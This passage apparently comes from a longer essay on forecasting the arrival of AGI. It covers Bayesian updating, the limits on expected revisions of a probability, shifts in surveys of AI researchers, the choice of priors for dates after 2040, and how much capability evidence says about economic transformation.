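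The skeptics' claim that AI had made no new discoveries is now out of date, given its progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcast host Patel explains that watching AI in fields where answers can be checked helped change his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and he now expects it by 2030. The skeptics' objection about learning has held up better. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that current models' inability to learn as people do still limits their usefulness at work.

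To partly separate people's priors from how they interpret evidence, you can ask two people who disagree what Bayes factor they would assign to a future result, such as a model matching the human technique in Epoch AI's test. If they give the same factor, their remaining disagreement comes from what they believed beforehand. If they give different factors, they disagree about what the test measures, and more results of the same kind may not bring their views closer.

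### When a change of view signals an error

Forecasts of advanced AI have changed a lot in a few years. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Someone whose forecasts keep moving in the same direction may have failed to account for something they already knew.

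A coherent reasoner can often predict the *direction* of the next change, but the average of all the possible changes must be zero. The yearly model shows how this works. At the end of 2020, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, it gave a 1.6% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026, which would have raised the forecast for 2036 to 100%. The other 98.4% of the time, the forecast would fall to 2.6%. The average is

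$$0.016 \times 100\% + 0.984 \times 2.6\% \approx 4.2\%$$

which is the forecast it started from. A fall was almost certain, but it was small, and the unlikely rise would have been huge.

The chance that your probability will ever reach *x* times its present value also can't be more than 1 in *x*, or the average of your possible future probabilities would exceed your present one. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a 1% chance should therefore see at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%, even counting the possibility that AGI arrives. For someone at 8%, the limit is 16%. A person who has gone from 1% to 50% since 2021 has either seen very surprising evidence or started too low.

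The usual mistake is to expect a development but leave it out of the forecast until it happens. Suppose that in 2024 you gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2036. You also thought AI was 80% likely to be writing most software by 2026, and if you had already seen that happen, you would have given AGI by 2036 a 30% chance. Your forecast should then have been at least 0.8 × 30%, or 24%. If your probability jumps when AI does what you expected, your earlier forecast was wrong, though the new one may be right. People easily make this mistake because an improvement they have only imagined feels less real than one they have used.

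Not every large revision is a mistake of this kind. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts had shortened only slightly by August, then moved sharply in November. If the speedup estimate behind the November change is right, the evidence was a real surprise, because the group's simulation had given such a large speedup less than a 4% chance.

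Someone who finds that an old estimate was badly wrong should replace it at once, because revising it gradually to look consistent would keep part of the error.

### Dates after 2040

The prior matters more for late dates than for the next few years. A forecaster who thinks current methods will probably lead to AGI still has to say what happens if they don't. Suppose AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2040, and the forecaster falls back on the yearly model, which by then has 84 failures:

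| First-trial probability | AGI from 2041 to 2100, if not before | AGI by 2100, with a 60% chance by 2040 | AGI by 2100, with a 20% chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 25% | 70% | 40% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 65% | 31% |
| 1/1000 | 5% | 62% | 24% |

The choice of prior changes the forecast for 2100 by only 8 percentage points for someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2040, but by 16 points for someone who gives it a 20% chance.

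The expert panel's answers imply that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2039, it still has about a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, compared with 14% in the middle row. So rather than falling back on anything like this prior, the experts seem to think that what they have seen of AI would still be informative after a long delay. This is reasonable if today's systems have permanently reduced what is left to invent. But a delay of more than a decade, despite vast spending, would also suggest that something hard was missing, and the 75% may not allow enough for that.

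Expert disagreement is another reason to keep some probability on late dates. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, the panel's middle 50% runs from 2039 to 2065. Well-informed people from different fields disagree by decades, and anyone who gives a range of only a few years must believe that most of them are wrong. The same disagreement is a reason to keep substantial probability on the next few years.

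A wide range of possible dates doesn't justify planning only for the one you prefer. If there is a 20% chance that AGI will make a five-year project pointless before it is finished, the project's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. The project may still be the best option, but someone should also be preparing for AGI to arrive that early.

### From capable AI to a changed economy

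Evidence about what AI can do is weaker evidence about how quickly it would change the world. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often combine: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. METR's study of Anthropic bears most directly on the first. A forecaster who accepts the first two still needs another basis for the third, such as the history of electricity or the growth eras discussed earlier.

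Researchers have begun asking about this step directly. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects on society in several hypothetical situations. METR notes that some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy while others are skeptical, so people who accept the same measurements can still disagree about what will follow.

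The 2026 panel's answers suggest that AI could also be transformative before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be at least comparable to that of a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Their other answers imply a lower chance, roughly 20%, of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but some experts apparently expect the transformation to come first.

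Forecasts of explosive economic growth can still depend heavily on the economic prior. Davidson puts the probability of such growth this century at at least 10%. Someone who became certain that sufficiently advanced AI will arrive in time would raise that minimum only to about 33%. Raising it further would require evidence about bottlenecks, investment and how quickly businesses adopt AI, which tests of the models alone can't provide.
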